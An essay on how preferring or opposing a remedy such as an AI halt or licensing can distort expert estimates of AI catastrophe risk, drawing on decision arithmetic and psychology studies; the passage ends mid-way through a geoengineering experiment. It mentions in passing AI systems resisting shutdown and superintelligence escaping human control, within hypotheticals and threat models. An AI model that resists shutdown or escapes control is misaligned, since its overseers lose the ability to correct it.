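# How a preferred remedy can distort expert estimates of AI risk

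## When a link between risk estimates and remedies is reasonable

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe, which they call P(doom). Many of them also favor or oppose particular policies, such as a halt to the most advanced systems, a licensing law, or the open release of models for anyone to run. Their estimates tend to match their policy preferences. This is partly reasonable, but it may also come from people judging the danger by whether they like a proposed remedy. Readers who rely on expert estimates need to distinguish the reasonable link from this bias.

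Max Tegmark and Dean Ball can read the same research, but they disagree widely about AI risk and what to do about it. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at practically everything) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes the ban. Soon after the call for a ban, Liron Shapira hosted a podcast debate between them, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, and asked each man for his P(doom). Tegmark answered over 90% and Ball about 0.01%.

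Shapira concluded that Tegmark's and Ball's policies were "totally downstream" of their risk estimates, and that if the two agreed on a figure such as 25% or 40%, they would start to propose similar things. A cynic would say that the policies came first, and that each man holds the estimate that helps him promote or defend his own. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but they also describe different events. Tegmark's 90% was the chance that humans lose control of AI if the United States continues to have no equivalent of its drug regulator for AI. Ball's 0.01% was the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people. The outcome Ball fears most is tyranny, with a few people controlling the technology, and he thinks licensing would make it more likely. Some of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from this difference in what they measure,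 and nobody can sensibly look for bias in the rest until both estimates cover the same event under the same conditions.

### Terms

A *remedy* is any action proposed to reduce a risk. The *baseline risk*, r0, is the probability of the harm if nobody adopts the remedy, and the *residual risk*, r1, is the probability of the harm if people do. The baseline reflects whatever companies and governments would do anyway, so Ball can reasonably factor in his expectation that the leading AI companies would hold back a model that looked able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would have held it back too if they had known it was harmful. People easily forget that the baseline includes what others would do anyway. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to asking for the risk of building superintelligence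 soon with present techniques. He said that developers will be using other techniques by then, and that somebody is bound to quote the answer as the risk on the current path.

*Attachment* means a stake for or against a remedy that comes from values, identity, reputation, work or money rather than evidence about the risk. *Framing* means presenting the same facts in a way that emphasizes one problem or remedy.

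Writers on this subject also use the word *priming*, which has two senses. In the loose sense, the only one that matters here, people hear a danger described by an advocate who wants a halt, and that framing influences their estimate of it. In the laboratory sense, an incidental cue that a person barely notices is supposed to alter their later behaviour. The best-known example is a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, who reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with infrared timing, the effect disappeared, and it returned only when the experimenters expected slow walking. Other findings of this type have also failed to replicate. We can infer little from these failures about whether an advocate's open argument can sway an estimate, and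 the fame of the old experiments is no evidence that it can.

### Why honest estimates and remedies go together

Suppose a person supports a remedy whenever the harm it should prevent is worth more than it costs:

(r0 − r1) × L > C

Suppose a remedy costs 1% as much as the loss it is meant to prevent, and would remove 40% of the risk of that loss. Someone who puts the risk without the remedy at 10% expects the remedy to cut it by 4 percentage points, well above the 1 point needed to justify the cost, and supports it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects a cut of 0.4 points and rejects it. The two have the same values and agree on the remedy's cost and effectiveness, so they disagree about the remedy only because they estimate the risk differently. The break-even point is a risk of 2.5%, because 40% of 2.5% is 1%.

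Real estimates fall on both sides of a line like that. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports results from a late-2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. The hypothetical remedy above would then offer a gain of 1.2 points by the expert's estimate and about 0.15 by the superforecaster's, so the typical AI expert should support it and the typical superforecaster should oppose it. The experts would also disagree among themselves, since the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

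How much such differences in risk estimates matter depends on the cost of the remedy. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in the forum thread *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1 in 10, argues that a sceptic at 1 in 100 might not be far from him in practice, because either number would make AI a key global priority. That is right for low-cost remedies. If the cost falls to 0.1% of the loss, the risk needed to justify the remedy falls to 0.25%, and both of them should support it. If the cost rises to 5%, the risk needed rises to 12.5%, and both should refuse. The tenfold difference changes the decision only for remedies with costs somewhere in between, and a halt to AI development may well be one of those.

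Someone's values can lead them to oppose a halt even if their r0 is very high. One respondent in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, named 80% as the lowest P(doom) at which developing AGI (AI with general ability at or above the human level) would become unacceptable. This person expected AGI to help end poverty, factory farming and ageing even if it disempowered humanity, and worried that a pause might become permanent. In the terms above, if a halt removed the whole risk, a threshold of 80% would mean that this person considered the halt four-fifths as bad as the loss. Doubts about the remedy can have the same effect. Ball thinks a licensing regime could well leave people less safe, and if r1 is no lower than r0, no baseline is high enough to justify the remedy.

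Risk estimates and remedies can also be reasonably correlated when both follow from the same view of how AI works. A second commenter in the LessWrong discussion believed that the step from AGI to superintelligence is short and that superintelligence almost certainly escapes human control. Anyone who believes this will put r0 very high and expect little from safety standards or better testing. That leaves a permanent halt as the remaining remedy, even for someone with no prior preference for halts.

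*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found this sort of clustering among 111 AI experts. Field asked them when humanity should build AGI and how far they agreed with various claims, on a scale from 1 to 5. On the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. The decision rule would produce this gap even among unbiased people, since anyone who trusts the off switch has a low r0 and little reason to forgo the benefits. The gap would also appear if enthusiasm for AGI led people to trust the switch. Field leans towards a third explanation, unfamiliarity. Of the respondents who knew the idea of scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed with the claim, against 41% of the rest. Only about a tenth of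 the people he wrote to replied, and because he measured beliefs and preferences at the same time, his data cannot settle which came first, so the correlation by itself is poor evidence of distortion.

Career choices also strengthen the link between risk estimates and remedies. People who think AI is dangerous go to work on its dangers, and some of them found organisations that campaign for a remedy. They become attached to the remedy, but their estimate came first. The *AI existential risk probabilities* essay grants a version of this, although it argues that estimates of AI risk run too high. It says that people are drawn into AI research by a belief that AI can change the world, and that it is rational for someone who thinks the technology is that powerful to fear a change for the worse. The essay also charges that a high P(doom) has become a way to signal commitment among people who work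 on AI safety, which is a different matter because someone who keeps an estimate high in order to belong has let attachment determine it.

### What a headline probability mixes together

Most published figures are single numbers with no remedy mentioned, and that produces a second kind of innocent correlation. Let q be the chance that people adopt the remedy. Either they do or they don't, so the overall probability of the harm, p, is the average of the two risks weighted by those chances:

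p = q × r1 + (1 − q) × r0

Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 20% without the remedy (r0) and 5% with it (r1). The first thinks the remedy has a 50% chance of being adopted and reports 12.5%. The second thinks it has a 10% chance and reports 18.5%. They agree about the technology and the remedy, and differ only about politics. Anyone who compared only the reported numbers would probably think the second forecaster was more worried about AI.

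An expert who expects a remedy to be adopted can give an overall risk estimate far below their baseline. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, has a note beside the entry of its founder, Joep Meindertsma: "The remaining 60% consists largely of 'we can pause'." That makes his headline figure about 40%. Suppose that 50 of those 60 points are futures in which a pause happens and works. Half of all futures then have no pause, and 40 points out of those 50 end badly, so his r0 would be 80%, twice his headline figure. Similarly, Tegmark's figure of over 90% was explicitly for a world without regulation. Later in the debate he called himself "quite optimistic", because he expects China to forbid a race to superintelligence and sees American security officials starting to treat it as a threat. The 90% figure is therefore his r0, and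 his p, which he did not state, must be a good deal lower.

The opposite mistake, reading p as r0, is just as easy. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, assuming that humanity takes significant steps to protect itself. Without them, he thinks the risk would be about twice as high. But *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of a talk by Ord, gives one in six as the chance of extinction "if we don't move to reduce these threats". A reader who takes the baseline from that account would put it at about half of what Ord believes.

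Changes in estimates over time need the same care. Ord gives two separate reasons why the existential risk from climate change now looks lower. People acted, so emissions are below what they would have been under business as usual. Scientists also narrowed the plausible range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and so learned that the risk had always been lower than they thought. Similarly, an AI expert whose P(doom) falls from 18.5% to 12.5% may have learned something reassuring about AI, or may only have seen a bill pass. If a campaigner's estimate jumps after the bill fails, the increase may be reasonable, because the failure lowers q and p should therefore rise.

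Press round-ups of these numbers rarely include this information. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists a 10–20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, beside a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The two figures describe different events, and neither comes with stated assumptions about what governments will do. Asking for r0 and r1 separately removes much of this problem.

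### Where the distortion begins

Distortion occurs when attachment to a remedy, rather than evidence, changes a person's r0 or their judgement of the remedy's benefits or drawbacks. This is a narrower claim than the usual accusation. The test is whether the same person, with the same evidence but no stake in the remedy, would give the same answer.

A financial stake in a remedy doesn't prove that an expert's risk estimate is distorted. According to Axios, many people dismissed a warning about superintelligence from Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, as a blunder or as marketing by fear, weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion. The money is a reason to check his estimate, but it doesn't show that he would have said anything milder without it. Axios also points out that prominent people have been saying much the same for years. Similarly, a firm built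 on openly released models may reasonably oppose restricting them because it would bear more than its share of the cost. The distortion starts if the firm's engineers begin to find the danger itself less plausible because of what the restriction would cost them.

The distortion can enter at any term of the decision rule. Suppose the same remedy removes 40% of the risk at a cost of 1% of the loss, and an advocate's evidence supports an r0 of 2%. The gain is 0.8 points, which is less than the cost. She can still justify the remedy by letting her estimate of r0 rise to 3%, by deciding that the remedy removes 60% of the risk, or by halving her estimate of its cost. An opponent whose evidence supports an r0 of 4% faces a gain of 1.6 points and should accept the remedy. He can still reject it by lowering r0 to 2%, halving his estimate of the remedy's effect, or doubling his estimate of its cost.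 In each case, only the first change appears in an estimate of the baseline, so a check confined to r0 would miss people who had distorted one of the other two terms.

A headline figure is an even less reliable sign of bias, because attachment to a remedy can push it in the unexpected direction. The earlier forecaster, with r0 at 20%, r1 at 5% and even odds of adoption, has a p of 12.5%. If attachment persuades him that the remedy would cut the risk to 1%, his p falls to 10.5%, and he sounds less worried than a neutral observer. An opponent who convinces himself that the remedy is useless raises his p. Whether attachment distorts r0 or r1 in practice depends partly on psychology, and an outsider can't infer it from whether a person supports or opposes the remedy.

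Proposing a remedy can also be evidence about the risk. If a regulator with access to unpublished test results proposes an emergency halt, a sensible outsider should raise r0, because regulators are more likely to propose halts when the results are bad. Similarly, if Ball is right to be confident that the companies would withhold a dangerous model and call the government, then a company that did so would give the public evidence of the risk. A demand for a halt is much weaker evidence when it comes from a group that has made the same demand every year regardless of the results. So a person who gives a higher estimate after hearing of a proposed halt may have been swayed by the advocate's alarm, or may have drawn a fair inference about what the proposer knows. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the alarm has to rule out that inference, for instance by telling participants that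 the proposer has seen the same information they have.

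## How liking or disliking a remedy can change a judgement of risk

Psychologists have described several ways in which liking or disliking something can affect a factual judgement about it. Each affects different judgements under different conditions, so a reader who suspects that an expert's judgement is distorted needs to know which one to look for. Most of the experiments tested students or online volunteers on subjects such as nuclear power, coffee and the death penalty, so applying the findings to AI experts is an inference.

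### One feeling behind two judgements

In the affect heuristic, a person who is unsure how risky something is relies on an overall feeling about it, and uses the same feeling to judge how useful it is. This would explain why people tend to see smoking and food additives as dangerous and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as useful and safe. The pattern has long been puzzling because societies tend to ban dangerous things that bring little benefit, so among the things still in use, risk and benefit should if anything rise together.

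Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) by putting people under time pressure. A rival explanation is that people reason their way to the pattern. When asked about the risk of cars, for example, they subtract the benefit and report a net figure. Subtraction takes longer than having a feeling, so if feelings are responsible, the pattern should get stronger when people have to rush. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items for risk and for benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, and the rest had no time limit.

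For each item, the researchers correlated the students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. The correlation averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. But the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. When the researchers instead calculated one correlation per student, the averages were −0.33 and −0.45, a difference that only approached significance. With so few students, the evidence is only suggestive.

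Their second experiment is more informative because it tried to change the feeling directly. A little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a paragraph about each one that covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated them again. One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record and federal inspectors at every plant. That group's average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph didn't mention benefits.

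Combining three technologies with four kinds of paragraph gave 12 such comparisons. Across them, the shift in the rating that the paragraph addressed correlated at −0.75 with the shift in the other rating. That figure describes group averages, and individuals were much less consistent. The paragraphs moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved against the prediction 23% of the time.

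*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. The correlations were −0.87 and −0.84. The table shows the average change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating of the quality that each paragraph did not mention.

| What the paragraph said | Rating it left out | Predicted change | Average change |
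|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The result in the last row did not replicate. People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their benefit ratings but did not see it as more dangerous. Two of the three low-benefit comparisons had also failed in the original study. Efendić and colleagues suggest that information about risk may stir up more feeling than information about benefit. Alternatively, people may know that useless things are rarely very dangerous, because people wouldn't tolerate them if they were.

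It is well established that changing one judgement can change the other. A feeling plausibly connects the two, but neither experiment proves this. Some participants may just read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The replication also did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, which was designed to separate feeling from reasoning.

A remedy also has risks and benefits, and liking or disliking it can change how someone judges them. The remedy described earlier removes 40% of a risk at a cost of 1% of the loss, so it is worth adopting if the baseline risk is above 2.5%. Someone who likes it might judge that it removes 50% of the risk and costs 0.8% of the loss, and would then support it at any baseline above 1.6%. Someone who dislikes it might say 30% and 1.2%, and would then support it only above 4%. These two people can agree that the baseline is 3% and still disagree about the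 remedy, because each has slightly adjusted both estimates to suit their preference.

The affect heuristic predicts that a person's estimate of the baseline, r0, will depend on their feeling about AI, because r0 is a judgement about AI. Liking a halt does not by itself predict a higher estimate. A person who dislikes AI will tend to judge it both dangerous and of little use. Lost benefits are a large part of a halt's downside, so this one feeling can raise the estimate of r0 and also make the downside seem smaller. A person who loves AI will tend to make the opposite errors. To separate the effects of feelings about AI from those of feelings about the remedy, a researcher would need people in whom the two conflict, such as AI enthusiasts who also want it licensed. If the heuristic is at work, their estimates of r0 should follow their feeling about AI, and their views of licensing's benefits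 and drawbacks should follow their feeling about licensing.

### Wishes that need a justification

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as the greater likelihood that people arrive at conclusions they want to arrive at. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince an impartial observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish affects which memories they search, which arguments they test and when they stop looking, but they feel objective because they did look at evidence.

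In one experiment, students read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although the heavy coffee drinkers among them presumably knew as much about coffee as the women who drank a lot of it. In a follow-up, the difference among women appeared only when they read that the disease was serious, so the doubt was limited to people for whom the claim was bad news.

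If Kunda is right, the distortion should be largest where the evidence leaves the most room for a respectable case on either side, and on AI risk it leaves a great deal. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament gave such different answers that a preference could shift one expert's estimate a long way without making it look eccentric. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving into AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), gives another reason in his essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026). He argues that expert intuition becomes reliable through practice with quick, clear feedback, and that forecasts about advanced AI get little or none.

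Time to think should also affect motivated reasoning and the affect heuristic differently. Rushing people should make them rely more on their feelings, while a motivated reasoner can use extra time to build a better case. Herd recounts a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who asked people to rate political arguments and told them to set their feelings aside. The participants with the strongest beliefs and most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of that time to attack them. An expert who has thought about AI for ten years is therefore less likely to be relying on a gut feeling, but may well have spent those years building motivated arguments for their estimate.

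Writers disagree about whether expertise makes this bias worse. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a commentary on research into moral and factual beliefs, argues that skilled reasoners are more vulnerable because they are better at distorting the facts that policy arguments rest on. Herd says that such findings have failed to replicate, but that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce the bias either.

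It is also easy to misjudge what someone wants. Hardly anyone who campaigns for a halt to AI development wants AI to kill people, and a campaigner with children has a strong motive to believe that it won't. But the campaigner may want to have been right, or to keep the respect of colleagues. An engineer at an AI company may want to believe that the work is harmless, but may also enjoy thinking that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. In solution aversion, people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy linked to it, so the conclusion they want to avoid is that something must be done.

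### Judgements that drift into line

People's judgements of evidence can be distorted even when they have no stake in the outcome, as Dan Simon, Chadwick Snow and Stephen Read showed in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (2004). Participants rated separate pieces of ambiguous evidence, and later rated the same pieces as parts of a case against a man accused of theft. Their ratings shifted to fit whichever verdict they were moving towards, even though the pieces had no logical bearing on one another. People leaning towards guilt came to see the incriminating evidence as stronger and the rest as weaker, and people leaning towards acquittal did the opposite.

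This process can be recognised when an expert changes a judgement that the new evidence doesn't address. Suppose an undecided expert reads a persuasive paper on how hard advanced AI will be to control, and comes to favour a halt. It is reasonable for her to raise her r0. If she also becomes more confident that China would join the halt and that it would do little to slow medical progress, the pressure towards coherence is probably the cause, since the paper had no bearing on either question.

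An outsider who sees only someone's final beliefs can't reliably tell whether a preferred remedy has distorted them. Tegmark's beliefs about the danger of AI and about China all support his policy, and Ball's beliefs about takeover and tyranny all support his. Coherence pressure would produce this pattern. But people whose beliefs happen to support the same policy are also more likely to become advocates than people who feel torn, so debates would feature them even if nobody's judgement had been distorted.

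Moral views of a remedy can also change beliefs about its effects. In many dilemmas, the rightness of an act in itself conflicts with its consequences. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often escape this conflict by coming to believe that the right act also has the better consequences. In one of their experiments, participants who read arguments about whether the death penalty is right or wrong in itself also changed their beliefs about whether it deters crime. Purely moral arguments contain no evidence about deterrence, so this change is hard to explain as a fair inference.

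Liu and Ditto found the same link between moral and factual beliefs on stem cell research, harsh interrogation and the promotion of condoms. The link was somewhat stronger among conservatives but also significant among liberals. The finding suggests that someone who thinks it wrong in itself to create a successor to humanity will be tempted to overestimate the danger of AI, and that someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a government to forbid people to run software will be tempted to overestimate how badly a ban would work. A researcher could test this by giving people only the moral argument and seeing whether their estimates of r0 and r1 change.

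Money may distort beliefs less than moral conviction does. *Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Values influenced people's factual beliefs in line with their political leanings, but financial incentives to distort those beliefs had no such effect. If that applies to AI experts, their convictions deserve at least as much scrutiny as their shareholdings. However, a payment in an online experiment differs greatly from a career or shares in a company about to go public.

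### Search, framing and company

An estimate of AI risk comes from years of reading and conversation, and bias can enter at many points. Herd writes that it can affect which hypotheses or framing people choose, how they select, judge and recall evidence, and which experts they trust.

His example of framing compares two well-known analyses. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed conditions that must all hold for humanity to avoid disaster, and put the risk above 90%. Part of this gap could come from the structure alone. Someone who knows very little might assign 60% to every item on a list of six. The risk is then about 5% if all six must happen for disaster, but about 95% if all six must happen for survival. Someone who already favours a halt may find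 it more natural to list the conditions for survival, while someone who opposes one may prefer to list the conditions for disaster. Having the same person work through both lists would check for this effect.

There is better evidence for bias in selection. Herd cites a 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues, in which the odds that people chose material supporting their view were 1.92 times the odds that they chose material against it. For bias in judging evidence, Herd estimates that people in most studies rate an argument 8% to 16% more highly when it suits them. The bias in recall is around 10% at most, and is sometimes reversed. A researcher can separate selection from judging by giving both sides the same reading. Their disagreement should shrink if it came from selection and persist if it came from judging.

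The people an expert reads and works with also distort the expert's estimates. People give more weight to evidence from experts they respect, and they tend to respect experts who agree with them. They also count the same opinion more than once. If one expert persuades a colleague, and a newcomer then treats their opinions as independent, the newcomer becomes more confident without any new evidence. As a result, estimates cluster among people who read each other's work or work together, even when everyone has seen the same research.

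Herd tries to estimate the combined effect of these biases. He gives each bias a factor by which it multiplies the odds of a favoured belief. He counts framing, selection, judging and recall once for the individual and once for their company, then multiplies the eight factors together. For his "typical thinker" the total is about 9, which he reduces to 6.6 on a guess that the biases don't all push the same way. That would raise confidence in a belief from the 50% it deserves to 86%. The figure is 69% for someone who takes care to read both sides, and 58% for someone who works hard to correct every bias.

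This is Herd's rough calculation, as he says repeatedly. He calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess" and gets the social factors by assuming that the company of others roughly doubles each effect. For the selection factor, he treats the ratio at which people choose congenial articles as the factor by which their odds are distorted, but the distortion depends on how persuasive each article is, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose a person reads four articles for a view and two against. If each article multiplies or divides the odds by 2, the imbalance multiplies the odds by 4. If each shifts them by a factor of 1.1, the imbalance raises them by only about a fifth. Herd's totals therefore don't measure how biased anyone is, although small biases can accumulate.

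For the advocate and the opponent from earlier, the size of the distortion depends heavily on whether the biases are separate. The advocate's evidence supports an r0 of 2%, the opponent's supports 4%, and the remedy is worth adopting above 2.5%. At each of the five steps (framing, selection, judging, recall and trust in experts), a bias multiplies the advocate's odds by 1.2 and divides the opponent's by 1.2. If all five biases are separate, together they multiply her odds and divide his by 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5.

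| How the five tilts combine | Total factor | Advocate's r0 (should be 2%) | Opponent's r0 (should be 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are separate | 2.49 | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Same, with Herd's reduction | 2.04 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Only two add anything new | 1.44 | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| All five are one tilt, counted five times | 1.20 | 2.4% | 3.4% |

In the first row, the person with the weaker evidence of danger gives an estimate three times as high as the other person's, and both reach the wrong decision about the remedy. In the last row, both estimates are still off, but neither crosses the 2.5% line. The steps probably overlap a good deal. People remember arguments they like partly because those are the ones they read, and they read them partly because experts they trust recommended them. Measuring the bias at each step in a separate study and multiplying the results will therefore count some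 of it twice. Herd's reduction allows for biases that push in different directions, but not for this overlap, which could shrink the total much more.

### When it is reasonable to discount unwelcome evidence

One could object that people who give less weight to evidence against their view may be reasoning correctly. Someone who has examined a hundred arguments for a claim and found them all bad can reasonably expect little from the next one. A surprising result is also a reason to doubt the study that produced it.

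Suppose two experts disagree about whether current training methods will produce AI systems that resist being shut down. One is 90% sure that they will, and the other thinks the chance is 10%. A new study reports that they will. Before seeing the result, both experts thought there was an 80% chance that the study was sound and a 20% chance that it was worthless. A sound study gives the right answer 95% of the time, while a worthless study's answer is a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the result, the first expert should be 87% confident that the study is sound, and the second only 53%. Their ratings of the same study differ widely even though neither expert is biased.

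This makes much of the evidence for motivated reasoning ambiguous. Herd cites a proof by Andrew Little (2025) that if researchers have only a stand-in for people's motives, such as their political party, and don't know what they believed beforehand, unbiased reasoning from different starting beliefs could always have produced the same results. Herd accepts the proof but doubts that a process should be called "rational" if it leads two equally capable people to disagree because of which evidence and friends they happened to encounter first.

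One way to tell a strong prior from a bias is to see whether the person changes his estimate at all. The sceptic is right to trust the study less, but its result is still about six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so he should go from 10% to 41%. A second, independent study with the same result should take him to 81%. His prior does not justify dismissing both studies and staying at 10%.

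Another sign that a preference is affecting someone's judgement is how they treat evidence that is welcome but surprising. A strong prior is a reason to doubt any surprising result, welcome or not. Suppose an advocate of a halt has always thought that one would be hard to enforce, and a study finds that it would be easy. If she accepts the study at once, after months of criticising less surprising studies that counted against a halt, she is following her preference. The same is true of an opponent of licensing who expected it to be fairly cheap but readily accepts a study that finds it ruinously expensive.

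Researchers can also measure beliefs and preferences separately. Herd describes a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies, with or without knowing the results. People rated the methods much lower when the results went against their politics, and their preferences had an effect beyond that of their prior beliefs. Researchers can also assign people a stake at random, so that it can't reflect anything they already knew. Hubeny and colleagues (2026) gave people a personality test, falsely told them they matched a certain nationality, and assigned them to that country's team. This trivial attachment had a small but statistically significant effect on their judgements of misinformation. Herd concludes from a handful of such studies that a good part of the usual effect is probably real motivated reasoning, though not all of it.

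Nobody can randomly assign AI experts to careers, but an outsider can ask each expert, before a study's results are known, whether its method is sound and how far each possible result would change their estimate. If an expert approves the method and then calls it worthless after an unwelcome result, a strong prior is a poor explanation for the change, because she already held that prior when she approved the method.

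## Testing the effect by changing the remedy and keeping the evidence fixed

A survey can show that people's estimates of a risk match their views of a remedy, but not which influenced the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked Americans about climate policy and found that, among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, people who believed more firmly in climate change were more likely to support a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme. The researchers acknowledged that doubts about climate change may have led people to oppose these policies, or the reverse.

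Surveys about AI leave the same question open. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used the risks that 1,099 Americans saw in AI to predict their support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems.

An experiment can separate the two explanations. Everyone reads the same evidence about a danger, and a computer randomly assigns each person to read also about a halt, a licensing law or no remedy. Apart from chance differences, the groups have the same mix of values, knowledge and prior beliefs. If their estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the remedy text must have caused the difference. A survey before and after a talk lacks this comparison, because nobody in the audience hears the evidence without the speaker's remedy.

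The test compares estimates of the baseline risk, r0, because learning that a remedy exists is no reason to change them. Comparing estimates of the overall probability, p, would work poorly, because someone who hears of a promising remedy may reasonably conclude that the harm has become less likely.

The experimenter needs to know beforehand how each person feels about the remedy, and check whether its effect on their estimate depends on that feeling. Comparing only the groups' averages could miss the effect. If proposing a halt raises the estimates of people who like halts and lowers those of people who dislike them, the average may not change.

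### Experiments on solution aversion

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies of whether people doubt a problem because they dislike its usual remedy. Three concerned environmental science, which Republicans tend to doubt more than Democrats do. The fourth concerned crime and tested for the same effect among people who support gun control.

The climate experiment is the best known. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, the university's own account of the research, reports that Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others read about a free-market policy, such as one that relied on new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of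 those who read about regulation said that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

In the crime experiment, the danger was violent home break-ins and the remedy was either looser or tighter gun laws. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the remedy was looser laws. Another experiment was about air pollution that damages the lungs. Campbell and Kay again attribute part of Republicans' doubt to a conflict between their values and the usual remedies.

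Republicans in the experiment predicted a larger temperature rise after reading about green technology than after reading about regulation, which is hard to explain as a reasonable response to the remedy. A Republican who trusts markets more than regulators should expect green technology to prevent more of the warming, and so should predict a smaller rise.

Another innocent explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that readers use the remedy to guess where the forecast came from. They may infer that a temperature forecast came from environmental campaigners if it appears next to a carbon tax, and from a more neutral source if it appears next to a market policy. People who distrust campaigners would then have a reason to believe the forecast less when it appears with the tax. Even if they were wrong about the source, their doubt would come from a judgement of credibility and not from a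 wish to avoid the tax.

The comparison is also between two remedies, so it doesn't show whether the tax made Republicans more sceptical than they would have been with no remedy, the market policy made them less sceptical, or both.

The samples were also small. Duke Today reports that the three experiments had between 120 and 188 people each. Even 188 people, divided between two parties and two remedies, make an average of 47 per group. If 30 Republicans had read each version of the climate text, the 95% confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from about 10 to 56 points, which covers anything from a minor influence on belief to a dominant one. The researchers called for larger samples.

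It is unclear how well the effect replicates. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reported four further experiments, but two of its three authors also wrote the 2014 paper, so this is not an independent test. The experiments began with issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ. When each issue was paired with a remedy that suited one side, the two sides diverged. People played down an issue when its remedy conflicted with their politics and exaggerated it when the remedy fitted. The researchers call the second tendency *solution attraction*. It matters for AI because it predicts that a remedy people like can raise their risk estimates, in addition to one they dislike lowering them.

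However, these experiments measured how important or concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved, not how probable they thought it was. Under the decision rule, a problem deserves more attention if a good remedy exists, because (r0 − r1) is larger. Someone who thinks that markets work and regulation doesn't can therefore reasonably give an issue higher priority after reading about a market remedy. Only a change in their estimate of r0 would clearly count as distortion.

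### The geoengineering experiment

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, for *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* (preprint 2012, final version 2015). Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset climate change, such as by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

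Each person first read one of three invented news stories. In the "anti-pollution" story, a scientific society called for a limit on carbon dioxide stricter than the United Nations target. In the geoengineering story, the same society called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The control group read about a town board that wanted property developers to guarantee the cost of new traffic lights.

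Everyone then read the same article, which the researchers had assembled from real papers and attributed to an invented journal. It reported that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, and that the planned limits on emissions would not prevent rising seas and severe droughts.

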